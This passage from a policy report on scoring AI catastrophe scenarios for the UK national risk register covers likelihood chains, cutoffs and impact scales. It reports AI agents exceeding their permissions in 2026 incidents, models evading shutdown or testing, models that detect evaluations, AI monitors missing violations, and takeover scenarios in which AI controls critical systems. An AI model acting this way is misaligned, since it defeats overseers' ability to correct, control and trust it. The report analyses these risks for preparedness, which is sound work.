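Critics can object that the third version has no place in an emergency register. No quantity of generators or hospital beds would be enough if people never regained control. Somani and colleagues partly support this objection, warning that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A local council that received this scenario could do very little with it.

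This is a good argument against planning a response, but emergency planning also covers what happens before an emergency. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese law divides emergencies into four phases, starting with prevention and preparedness, followed by surveillance and warning. A Chinese standards committee has adopted this four-phase system for AI. Planners can work on the first two phases even if the last, rehabilitation and reconstruction, would never come.

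The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a five-level scale for early warning signs, such as an AI getting around shutdown mechanisms or changing its behaviour to evade testing. At level 0, nobody has observed any signs. At level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. The 2026 incidents arguably reached level 2, because they affected real organisations and three separate bodies found agents acting beyond their instructions.

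For the irreversible version, a writer could replace the duration and recovery fields with the last point at which people could have stopped the process and the signs they could have seen before then. Suppose that point comes when an AI system controls the computers engineers would need to switch it off. A regulator could forbid operators to give any agent that kind of control, and inspectors could treat any agent that had it as a warning sign. These tasks fall to regulators, data-centre operators and AI developers, so there would be little reason to send the scenario to councils.

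This reply assumes that people will see the warning in time. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for seven months, and a system that hid its behaviour could take longer to find. A warning level also achieves little unless someone has decided in advance what it triggers, such as which companies must pause which systems and who gives the order. Officials could test this by running the ten-day example as an exercise. If the operator cannot tell which agents are still running, or nobody knows who may order a shutdown, officials have found a weakness that would also matter in the irreversible version.

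## Estimating likelihood and setting the cutoff

The ten-day data-centre scenario still needs a likelihood estimate. An assessor needs one to decide whether serious incidents caused by AI agents belong in the assessment at all, and whether the worst plausible version is the contained breach, the ten-day outage or the permanent loss of control. These decisions are separate because officials could include agent incidents and still plan for a version that is far too mild, or one so extreme that no hospital could use it.

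### The circular definition

Planners find the worst plausible version of a risk by excluding the "highly unlikely extremes", so they need to know how unlikely each version is. Hydrologists can estimate this for river floods from records, but AI assessors lack the probabilities they need to set the cutoff. They also cannot estimate a probability before they have a scenario, because a likelihood score applies to an event of a stated severity.

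For most risks, assessors resolve this circularity through a few rounds of revision. They draft a scenario, estimate its likelihood, and make it milder if it seems too unlikely or harsher if it seems too likely. For AI, expert estimates differ so much that assessors may never settle on one version, however many times they revise it.

The NSRA guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published also let officials leave a risk out of the assessment altogether for lack of evidence. No department then has to collect that evidence. Sam Hilton warned a House of Lords inquiry about this problem in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, and expected the UK to be poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. A member of the inquiry's committee later told the Lords that the system was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC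 Report) Debate* (2023).

### Numbers in the older guidance

Before the NSRA, the British government assessed civil emergencies in a National Risk Assessment, which used a numerical cutoff for hazards. Its guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), required a hazard to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. Threats from attackers had to be supported by credible intelligence instead, as they later did for the NSRA.

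The later NSRA minimum of 1 in 100,000 applied "over the next one to two years". For a one-year period, this is almost exactly the same test as 1 in 20,000 over five years, which works out at 1 in 100,000 a year. For a two-year period, it would admit risks half as likely. The guidance misstates 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. The correct figure is 0.001%.

A risk must meet these minimums to get into the assessment, but officials cannot be using them to choose the worst plausible version of that risk. Officials put the likelihood of the present pandemic scenario at 5–25%, at least 1,000 times the minimum of 1 in 20,000. The most severe pandemic that met the minimum would be much worse than the one in the assessment.

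Public definitions of the reasonable worst case give no numerical cutoff. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 register, discounts "highly unlikely variations", and the UK government's 2026 guide uses similar words. Officials cannot be using the phrase as intelligence analysts do, because the analysts' "highly unlikely" band includes the pandemic itself.

An assessor writing an AI scenario therefore has an old numerical cutoff for admitting scenarios, no numerical cutoff for severity, and no historical frequency to compare with a cutoff. Near misses, capability tests, a chain of probabilities and expert judgement can partly replace the missing frequency.

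### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become an emergency but did not. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they can provide a count when disasters are too rare to count. The 2026 incidents show that an agent can exceed its permissions without anyone asking it to, and they provide real detection times.

The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI described in detail are too few to show how often a small incident grows into a large one. There are seven, counting AISI's as one, and none interrupted an essential service. With no severe case among seven, the true share of incidents that become severe could still be as high as 35%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The illustrative figures below imply a share of 0.15%. Confirming a share that low from experience alone would take about 2,000 incidents without a severe one.

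The count also depends on who looks for incidents and who reports them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs another Commons committee, had asked the government whether its reporting requirements were adequate, in a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

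A bill before Parliament would improve the data on some incidents. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it would bring data centres into the cyber security rules and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It is unclear whether an operator would have to report damage its own AI agent did to its systems, because no attacker is involved.

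Reports of attacks can rise sharply for several reasons that an assessor cannot separate. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). His statement is evidence of a rise that earlier counts of major incidents did not show. But he gave no totals, and some of the increase may come from victims recognising or reporting AI's involvement more often.

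Why each near miss ended well matters as much as the number of near misses. If a safeguard stopped the agent, the same safeguard will probably work again, but if the agent happened to find only unimportant files, the next agent might find important ones.

### Capability tests

In a capability test, researchers give an AI system a task under fixed conditions and check whether it succeeds. They can repeat the test with each new model, before anyone is harmed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of such tests. The results are most useful for ruling out a scenario. If no system can complete a step the scenario requires, the scenario's likelihood is close to zero until one can.

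A positive result is harder to use, because a model's ability to do something is weak evidence of how often it will do it. A model that breaks into a simulated company in every test might never attempt a break-in during ordinary work. The assessor needs to know how often the model will have an opportunity and how often it will act on it.

Models can also often tell when they are being tested, which weakens tests of behaviour. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs in AISI's evaluation. Bengio and colleagues had already warned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this was becoming more common and made testing less reliable. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well in real use.

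Faisal also reports that, in the same evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought (the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts). An operator in the data-centre scenario that relied on one AI system to watch another might have a similar problem. An assessor who assumes that operators will stop 95% of incidents quickly would need to know how else they detect them.

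Researchers could run a more direct test by putting an agent in charge of a simulated data centre, giving it conflicting instructions, and counting how many of 1,000 runs end with it changing forbidden settings. This would estimate the chance of misbehaviour in each conflict. The assessor would still have to ask operators how often such conflicts arise on real sites.

### A chain of probabilities

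An assessor can also divide the scenario into steps, estimate each one and multiply. Engineers have long used this method for nuclear power stations, where they must estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. For the ten-day outage, the chain might look like this. **All four inputs are illustrative.**

| Step | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| An agent running live systems in a UK data centre acts beyond its permissions and disrupts them | 2 times a year |
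| The operator fails to stop it within a day | 0.05 |
| If so, the disruption reaches services that many hospitals or payment firms share | 0.1 |
| If so, it lasts more than a week | 0.3 |

The result is 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003 severe incidents a year, or about one every 330 years. The chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.003*t*). This is 1.5% over five years, which scores 3 for likelihood, and 0.6% over two years, which scores 2.

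Small changes to the inputs have a large effect:

| Case | Five years | Score | Two years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values above | 1.5% | 3 | 0.6% | 2 |
| All three probabilities doubled | 11.3% | 4 | 4.7% | 3 |
| All three probabilities halved | 0.19% | 1 | 0.07% | 1 |
| Incidents double each year, from 2 to 32 | 8.9% | 4 | 0.9% | 2 |

Changing the probabilities by no more than a factor of two could put the five-year score anywhere from 1 to 4. Few assessors could claim to know these probabilities more accurately than that.

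However, the extreme cases need all three errors to point the same way. Suppose each probability is equally likely to be half the stated value, correct, or double. Of the 27 possible combinations, one gives a score of 1, nine give a 2, thirteen a 3 and four a 4. The average chance across all 27 is about 2.3%, higher than the 1.5% from the central values, because doubling adds more than halving takes away. An assessor could reasonably publish a score of 3 with a long uncertainty line.

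Errors in these estimates may well be in the same direction, because an agent that is good at avoiding its operator's controls would be harder to stop, would have longer to reach shared services and would take longer to remove. For the same reason, each probability must be conditional on the previous steps having happened. Perhaps one in ten of all incidents would reach shared services, but among incidents that have already run for a day the share might be three in ten, which would raise the five-year figure to 4.4%.

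The number of steps can also bias the estimate. A writer who divides one step into five will usually get a lower overall probability, because few people will put any single step at 99%, even when the previous ones make it almost certain. Omitting routes to the same outcome also makes the estimate too low. The chain above covers only agents that run data centres, but an agent at a telecoms company could cause a similar outage.

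The most useful result of the exercise may be a list of things to find out, such as how quickly staff can stop an agent and how many hospitals share an operator. Narrowing either estimate would improve the score more than further debate about whether AI is dangerous.

### Published risk models

Researchers have begun to build larger models of this kind. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, produced nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts in a Delphi study and language models playing the part of experts provided the estimates, starting from AI systems' scores on hacking tests. The team then ran simulations that drew values from each estimated range,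 a fuller version of the 27 combinations above.

They found that AI made attacks faster and more effective, and let them reach more targets. An assessor of cyber entries could reuse their steps and their treatment of uncertainty. The weak point is that linking a test score to a real attack still depends on judgement. Using language models as experts makes the exercise cheaper, but their errors may all come from the same training data, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

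*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) covers a wider range of harms. It adapts the nuclear industry's method into a procedure in which assessors work through a list of hazards, trace how each could cause harm, and record a likelihood and a severity for each path. This helps assessors avoid missing paths to harm, but the likelihoods are still their own estimates.

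For the irreversible version, the best-known chain is older. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), estimated the chance by 2070 that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act with advanced abilities | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
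| Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power in ways that cause very great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, which shows how easily such totals change. The table is useful because a critic has to say which step is wrong. Someone who thinks companies will easily find safe designs can lower the 40% in the third row and see how much the total changes.

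### The time window

Under the government's rules, assessors would score the likelihood of the ten-day outage over five years, because nobody intends it. But AI agents change at least as quickly as malicious attackers, whose attacks assessors score over two years. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

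A two-year window would keep the estimate close to the available evidence, but it would end in December 2028. The scenario takes place in 2029, after operators have handed most routine work to agents, so the lower score would partly reflect a world in which the risk had not yet fully developed. Two years is also a short time to train engineers who can run a data centre without agents.

The five-year window has the opposite fault. If incidents double each year, 32 of the 62 incidents over the period fall in the final year, so more than half of the expected harm comes from the year assessors know least about.

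The five-year window is better for the official score, because readers will compare the scenario with accidental outages that assessors score over the same period. The assessor should publish the two-year figure beside it and show how the risk is spread over the five years. If most of the risk comes late, ministers have time to build a permanent response team. If it is spread evenly, they need contracts with outside specialists now. The assessor should not switch windows to obtain a preferred score, since under the doubling assumption the switch alone would change the score from 4 to 2.

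### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting probabilities from specialists or forecasters. It can be quick, and it can cover questions that no test or incident can answer. But the answers may depend as much on who is asked and how the questions are worded as on the evidence.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs et al., 2023), remains the most thorough attempt to obtain long-term estimates. The participants were 80 experts on various catastrophic risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. They forecast alone, then in teams, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

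The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

Later results have not shown who was right. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' better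 record on AI progress is some reason to give their risk estimates more weight, though forecasting what AI can do is a different skill from forecasting whether it will kill people.

#### Effects of wording

Surveys reach more people but give them less time to think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome arising from an inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording must have affected the answers.

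GO-Science raised similar problems in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). It found that surveys about AI often use different definitions, small samples and respondents who may not be typical, and that quantitative forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. GO-Science recommended combining forecasts with qualitative evidence. The experts it consulted predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never.

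#### Recent estimates

A better design is to ask forecasters to estimate the risk if AI reached a defined ability. Williams, Righetti, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% assuming there were also compulsory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models.

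Most of the experts expected AI to pass that test only after 2030, but the researchers found that a model released in April 2025 had already passed it. The 1.5% estimate therefore applied immediately, and the assessor could use it without convening the panel again. Conditional forecasts are valuable for AI because people often misjudge when an ability will arrive but can still have useful views about its consequences.

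AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a greater than 10% chance that AI could pose a "species-ending risk" within ten years. According to Gaydio, he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about AI building a smarter version of itself. Hubinger knows the technology well, but this is one person's estimate, and journalists reported it because it was alarming. An assessor should use it to mark one end of the range and then look for the reasons behind it.

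#### Converting long-term estimates

To compare these figures with the register, an assessor has to convert them to five-year figures. The simplest way is to assume the risk is the same every year.

| Estimate | Stated chance | Over five years at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
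| AI experts: at least a tenth of people killed by 2100 | 12% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters: at least a tenth of people killed by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.14% |
| Grace and colleagues: extinction or permanent loss of power within 100 years | 5% | 0.26% |
| Hubinger: "species-ending risk" within 10 years | Over 10% | Over 5% |

Estimates of the likelihood of the worst outcomes range from 0.02% to over 5%, a more than 200-fold difference. They span scores from 1 to 4, so their average would not represent anyone's opinion.

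The assumption of a constant rate is weak, because AI in 2022 could not have taken over anything and the forecasters presumably expected most of the risk to come later. If the yearly risk instead doubles every ten years, the experts' 3% gives only about 0.006% for the first five years after the tournament, and the superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 0.0007%. The experts' figure would then narrowly pass the older test of 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) and the superforecasters' would fail, whereas both would pass easily at a constant rate. But if AI is arriving sooner than the participants expected, as the 2025 check suggests, even the constant rate could be too low.

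Another common mistake is to use an estimate for the wrong group of events. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century is as high as one in six. That figure covers every cause, with AI and pandemics among the most likely, so it is too high for AI alone.

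None of these exercises covers a ten-day outage. To estimate its likelihood, an assessor would have to ask a new panel that includes people who run data centres and hospitals as well as AI specialists. The assessor should ask panellists for the probability of each step in the chain and, separately, of the whole event. If a panellist's estimates for the steps multiply to 0.5% but their direct estimate is 10%, they either had another route in mind or had not thought the steps through.

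### What remains unknown

On 29 November 2026 the directors of AISI sent the prime minister the government's most recent expert advice on risks from advanced AI, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In the passages that Burnham read to MPs, they reported that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They considered it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could build better AI without any people involved.

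Their main conclusion, about which they "remain highly uncertain", was that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also found no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

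An assessor cannot turn "highly uncertain" into a likelihood band, because low confidence in an estimate does not mean the probability is low. A lack of evidence that safeguards will work is also different from evidence that they will fail.

The illustrative chain keeps one input, the chance of failing to stop an agent, at 0.05 for five years, but the directors' letter gives a reason to think that it could rise. If it rose steadily to 0.10 by the fifth year, and incidents also doubled annually, the five-year chance of the outage would increase from 8.9% to about 15%, but the score would stay at 4.

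In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control, although the systems were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. In the ten months since, some of these abilities have advanced considerably, but that does not show whether systems would use them against people's wishes.

### Three possible cutoffs

With this evidence, officials could set a numerical cutoff for likelihood, require a credible causal path, or apply no cutoff to irreversible harm.

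#### A numerical cutoff

With a numerical cutoff, officials treat different risks alike and outsiders can check the decision. Applying the cutoff to the ten-day outage also requires less precision than choosing its score. The estimated rate would have to be 300 times lower to fall below the cutoff of 1 in 20,000 over five years. Even with all three probabilities halved, it is almost 40 times the cutoff. An assessor can therefore be confident that the outage belongs in the assessment without knowing whether its score should be 1 or 4.

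The number matters much more when choosing the worst plausible version. Suppose, again for illustration, that the outage has a one in ten chance of spreading to a second operator. If it spreads, it has a one in ten chance of lasting more than a month, and if it lasts that long, there is a one in a hundred chance that engineers never recover the systems.

| Version | Five-year chance | Included with a 1% cutoff? | Included with a 1 in 20,000 cutoff? |
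|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days, one operator | 1.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Two operators | 0.15% | No | Yes |
| Two operators, more than a month | 0.015% | No | Yes |
| No recovery | 0.00015% | No | No |

Planners would prepare for the ten-day outage if the cutoff were 1%, and for a month-long failure at two operators if it were the old minimum. The government has never published a reason to prefer either cutoff, though judging by the pandemic entry, it seems to use something closer to 1% in practice. Officials should choose the cutoff before they see the estimates, so that nobody can adjust it to get a convenient scenario.

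The last row also shows that relying on a single chain can be misleading. Its figure is about 160 times lower than the lowest one in the earlier table, which was derived from the superforecasters' estimate for extinction. This is most likely because an irreversible loss of control would not begin as a data-centre fault. It would need its own chain, and experts disagree about every step.

#### A credible causal path

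Officials could instead include any version of a scenario if they can describe a credible path from present conditions to the harm. They already do something similar for terrorism when they rely on evidence of intent and capability. This test suits AI because assessors can examine the evidence for each step without inventing a probability.

The test is also easy to pass. A good writer can connect almost any two events, and a detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. To make passing harder, officials could allow at most one step that lacks evidence from a real event or a realistic test. The ten-day outage would probably still pass, because its only unsupported step is that one failure would reach so many hospitals, which officials can check.

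GO-Science said in 2023 that the irreversible version would require AI systems to outpace the measures against them, gain control of critical systems and be able to avoid being switched off. AISI's letter supports the concern about the first condition but doesn't show that it will be met. Tests and incidents provide some evidence of agents evading controls, but there is none of AI controlling critical systems against people's wishes. At least one condition, and arguably two, would lack evidence, so the decision would depend on how strictly officials apply the test.

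GO-Science found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, and reported that many experts considered one highly unlikely. Officials would therefore include such a threat if they kept every risk they could not rule out, but exclude it if they dropped risks that experts consider highly unlikely.

#### No cutoff for irreversible harm

The case for a special rule is that people cannot learn from an irreversible disaster and prepare better for the next one, and that the harm is large enough to matter even at a very low probability. At the superforecasters' 0.02% over five years, an event that killed the whole UK population of about 67 million would have an expected toll of roughly 16,000 deaths, which a cutoff would ignore.

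But without a cutoff, officials would have to consider every imaginable disaster, and a large enough claimed harm would justify spending on any of them. They would have no way to choose between a loss of control, which many specialists take seriously, and an invented catastrophe.

The three rules work best for different tasks. For recoverable incidents, officials should publish a numerical cutoff, compare the whole range of estimates with it, and use the causal-path test only when the range falls on both sides. They should exempt irreversible loss of control from the cutoff and record it separately, with the evidence for each step and the measures that could interrupt it. To keep invented scenarios out of that record, they could require at least one step to have happened outside a laboratory.

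Choosing a cutoff also means deciding how much risk the public should accept. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds for AI, so an assessor who applies a cutoff today is partly making that decision for ministers and should say so in the entry.

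## Scoring the impact of catastrophic outcomes

Once officials have decided that the ten-day data-centre outage is plausible enough to plan for, they have to score how much harm it would do. The register's method works fairly well for the outage but badly for an irreversible loss of control, because it gives the same score to every disaster above a certain size.

### Scoring the ten-day outage

The scenario does not yet include deaths or costs, so suppose that 60 people die, 300 are injured or become ill, and the economy loses £3 billion. These figures are illustrative, but an assessor should show how they reached their own figures so that reviewers can challenge each part of the estimate.

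Most of the deaths result from hospitals working on paper. Twenty-five trusts are without records for ten days, or 250 trust-days, and one extra death for every five trust-days gives 50 deaths. Postponed operations cause another 10 during the three months of recovery. Financial losses include £1.8 billion from 600 customers losing an average of £300,000 a day for ten days. The other £1.2 billion covers lost data, the hospital backlog and the operator's six months without agents.

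| Dimension | Main harm | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 60 deaths and 300 casualties | 3 | Published thresholds |
| Economy | £3 billion | 4 | Published threshold |
| Essential services | 25 hospital trusts lose records; a tenth of card payments disrupted | 3 | Comparison with larger outages in the register |
| Behavioural | Public anger; people rush to withdraw cash | 3 | Guess |
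| Security | Little effect on the police or armed forces | 1 | Guess |
| International | Some foreign customers lose services | 1 | Guess |
| Environment | Almost none | 0 | Little doubt |

According to the UK government's 2026 guide, the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions drive the impact score, so the outage's economic cost should give it a score of 4, or significant. The exact formula is not public, and the choice of formula can change the score considerably. In evidence for the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, described an older method that averaged the dimensions and said the result was not meaningful. Averaging would give the outage 2.1, which would label a £3 billion disaster "limited", the same as one that costs tens of millions.

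The score would still be 4 with fairly large errors in the estimates. The cost could be a third as high or three times as high and still be in the billions. Deaths alone would justify a 4 only if they passed 200, and would raise the score to 5 only if they passed 1,000. Reviewers may dispute which deaths count, because the UK Government's 2023 register counts only those "directly attributable to the incident", but leaving out the ten deaths from postponed operations would not change the score.

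The cost therefore deserves most of the reviewers' time. They could start by comparing it with the register's cyber attack on data infrastructure, which Infosecurity Magazine reported as costing hundreds of millions of pounds. The outage in the example has no attacker, yet its estimated cost is perhaps ten times as high. The operator may have more customers, or £300,000 a day may be too high. But even at £30,000 a day the total would be £1.38 billion, nearly all of it for recovery, so the recovery estimate needs checking just as much as the daily figure.

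The guesses don't affect the overall score, but they could affect whether the scenario gets into the assessment. Under the older NSRA method released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a risk that scored 0 in several categories was unlikely to meet the minimum for impact. If an assessor changed the two scores of 1 to 0, the outage would have three zeros, and an official applying that rule might question whether it belonged in the assessment, despite its cost.

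### The ceiling

An event that kills 1,001 people in the UK gets the top impact score of 5, and so does one that kills 20 million. Below the top score, each threshold for deaths is about five times the one before. If officials extended the scale in the same steps, a score of 5 would cover events with up to 5,000 deaths, the pandemic scenario's 840,000 deaths would score 9, and the death of the whole population would score 11.

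The missing steps can reverse the order of two risks. Both scenarios below are hypothetical, and all the deaths are in the UK.

| | Smaller disaster | Larger disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,000 | 20 million |
| Chance over five years | 2% | 0.1% |
| Impact score | 5 | 5 |
| Likelihood score | 3 | 1 |
| Expected deaths (deaths × chance) | 40 | 20,000 |

The larger disaster has an expected death toll 500 times higher than the smaller one, but a reader of the risk matrix would take it to be the lower priority. The matrix, on which officials plot likelihood against impact, shows both disasters in the top row, with the larger one two columns to the left, among the least likely risks. Its expected death toll would remain higher until its probability fell below 1 in 500,000, far below the old cutoff of 1 in 20,000.

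A risk's position on the matrix can affect planning. In the older NSRA method, officials used the matrix to decide which risks were likely to need their own plans. For severe but less likely risks, they chose between a specific plan and a generic one. They could also leave out a risk if a more likely one had a similar impact. An official who compared only the scores could therefore leave out a larger disaster by mistaking it for a duplicate of a smaller one.

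Planners might reply that expected deaths are the wrong measure, because they need to know how many deaths preparation could prevent. Suppose a good plan would save a tenth of the victims of the smaller disaster, but only one in a thousand victims of the larger one. When the probability of each disaster is included, the plan for the smaller one saves an expected 4 lives and the plan for the larger one saves 20. The larger disaster still scores higher, but by a factor of 5 instead of 500. If no plan could save anyone, money spent on the response would be wasted.

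For prevention, however, the larger disaster matters more. Reducing its probability from 0.1% to 0.09% would save an expected 2,000 lives, while eliminating the smaller disaster would save an expected 40. Most of the argument for taking extreme AI outcomes seriously in a risk assessment is therefore about prevention, and a score designed for emergency response captures it poorly.

The ceiling on scores matters less when people read the full entry. The pandemic entry gives the expected number of deaths, and central government would lead the response to any event of that size. CLTR argued in 2023 that the entry's 2.5% death rate among people who fall ill looked too low, and cited government advisers who had said in 2018 that a higher rate could not be ruled out. Doubling the rate would raise the toll to about 1.7 million. The score would stay at 5, but hospitals and mortuaries could plan for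 the new figure.

The ceiling becomes a serious problem when busy people use the matrix as a ranking. Sir Patrick Vallance, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, warned the House of Lords committee against judging how much attention a risk deserves directly from its position on the matrix. The committee concluded that the matrix could mislead and give a false sense of confidence.

### Harms that do not fit the scale

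Even with more steps at the top, the scale would fail to distinguish some of the worst AI outcomes from recoverable disasters.

**Irreversibility.** Assessors consider how long the harm lasts, but a very long recovery and no recovery can get the same score. For example, two AI incidents might each kill 3,000 people and cost £50 billion. Engineers remove the systems within a year of the first incident, but after the second, nobody can remove them and they still control resources that people need. Both incidents score 5, although the second leaves people unable to prevent the next disaster.

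**Harm in many countries.** Assessors mainly count harm inside the UK. If an AI incident killed 100 people in the UK and 2 million elsewhere, its human welfare score would be based on the 100. The older method would also count any British victims abroad. The international dimension covers consequences of the foreign deaths (damage to the UK's foreign relations, breaches of international law, displacement and migration) but not the deaths themselves.

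An international incident would also worsen the domestic harm. If data centres in 20 countries failed in the same week, many of the outside specialists in the ten-day scenario would be working elsewhere, and the UK outage might last a month. The writer has to include this effect in the duration because assessors don't score it separately.

The register covers some of the harm caused when responders fail. After COVID-19, the government added a measure of its ability to deliver services, and the security dimension includes the police and armed forces. But a failure of the responders also increases every other kind of harm. If the outage disabled ambulance control rooms, more than 60 people would probably die, and an assessor who raised only the essential services score would miss the extra deaths.

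The older NSRA method also assessed only single events, not several risks happening at once. For an AI scenario, the assessor could estimate the harm twice, first with responders working normally and then under the conditions in the 2022 US law. The difference would show how much the first estimate depends on outside help.

**Loss of political control.** Suppose that, within a few weeks, ministers discover that the AI systems running taxes, benefits and government purchasing now ignore new policies, and that no one can replace them without stopping the payments. Pensions still arrive on time, and nobody dies. Human welfare, the environment and essential services would score 0, and the economy might too. The security dimension does not measure whether an elected government can still govern.

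Because so many of its scores are zero, the scenario might be left out of the assessment. The 2026 entry on interference in democracy shows that officials can include some political harm in the register. But after interference, institutions can still investigate and hold another election, which might not be possible in this scenario. The gradual version of the scenario, which belongs among the chronic risks, has no impact score either.

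Different criteria would cover some of these gaps. The House of Lords committee recommended grouping risks with a system devised by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of it. Renn describes each risk with nine indicators, including whether the damage is reversible, how long it persists, how widely it spreads and how long it takes to appear. He then sorts risks into six classes by how they should be managed.

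An irreversible loss of control would fit the class Renn calls "Pandora's box", in which likelihood and impact are both uncertain and the damage is irreversible, persistent and wide-ranging. The ten-day outage is closer to "Cyclops", a class for high-impact events of uncertain likelihood, such as floods and earthquakes. The two versions of loss of control would therefore need different management, even though the same kind of technology causes both. Renn's indicators include social disorder and unfairness, but they too have a gap, since they would barely capture an orderly loss of political control.

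### Disagreement about severity

Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is and how severe it would be. Carlsmith estimated a 95% chance that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, and Hubinger has spoken of a "species-ending risk". Willis and colleagues, by contrast, found it unclear how losing control of a highly capable system would lead to a catastrophe.

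Part of this dispute concerns what counts as harm. Carlsmith treats humanity's permanent loss of power as a disaster in nearly every case, even before counting deaths. Someone who looks for a route from an AI failure to mass death could accept that people had lost power and still not consider it a catastrophe. More evidence about AI would not settle this disagreement. An assessor who scores only deaths and costs is effectively taking the second view, and should say so in the entry.

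Other disagreements are about facts: whether an AI system could hold resources that people were unable to take back, whether other AI systems would help people regain control or fail in the same way, and whether a system outside human control would have any reason to harm people on a large scale. Tests and incidents could gradually provide evidence on the first two questions. The third is harder, because the agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to finish a task and then stopped or were easy to stop.

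The 2022 forecasting tournament gives a rough way to separate severity from likelihood. Dividing the AI experts' median chance of extinction (3%) by their median chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity (12%) implies that about a quarter of such catastrophes would end in extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply about 18%. The two groups' medians for extinction differed by a factor of eight, but their implied chances that a catastrophe of that size would end in extinction were fairly close.

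This calculation is crude, since the two medians may come from different people. It also starts from a disaster that kills hundreds of millions, so an assessor cannot use it to judge whether an ordinary agent incident would kill 10 people or 10,000. But it suggests that experts who seem to disagree about severity may mostly disagree about whether the disaster would begin.

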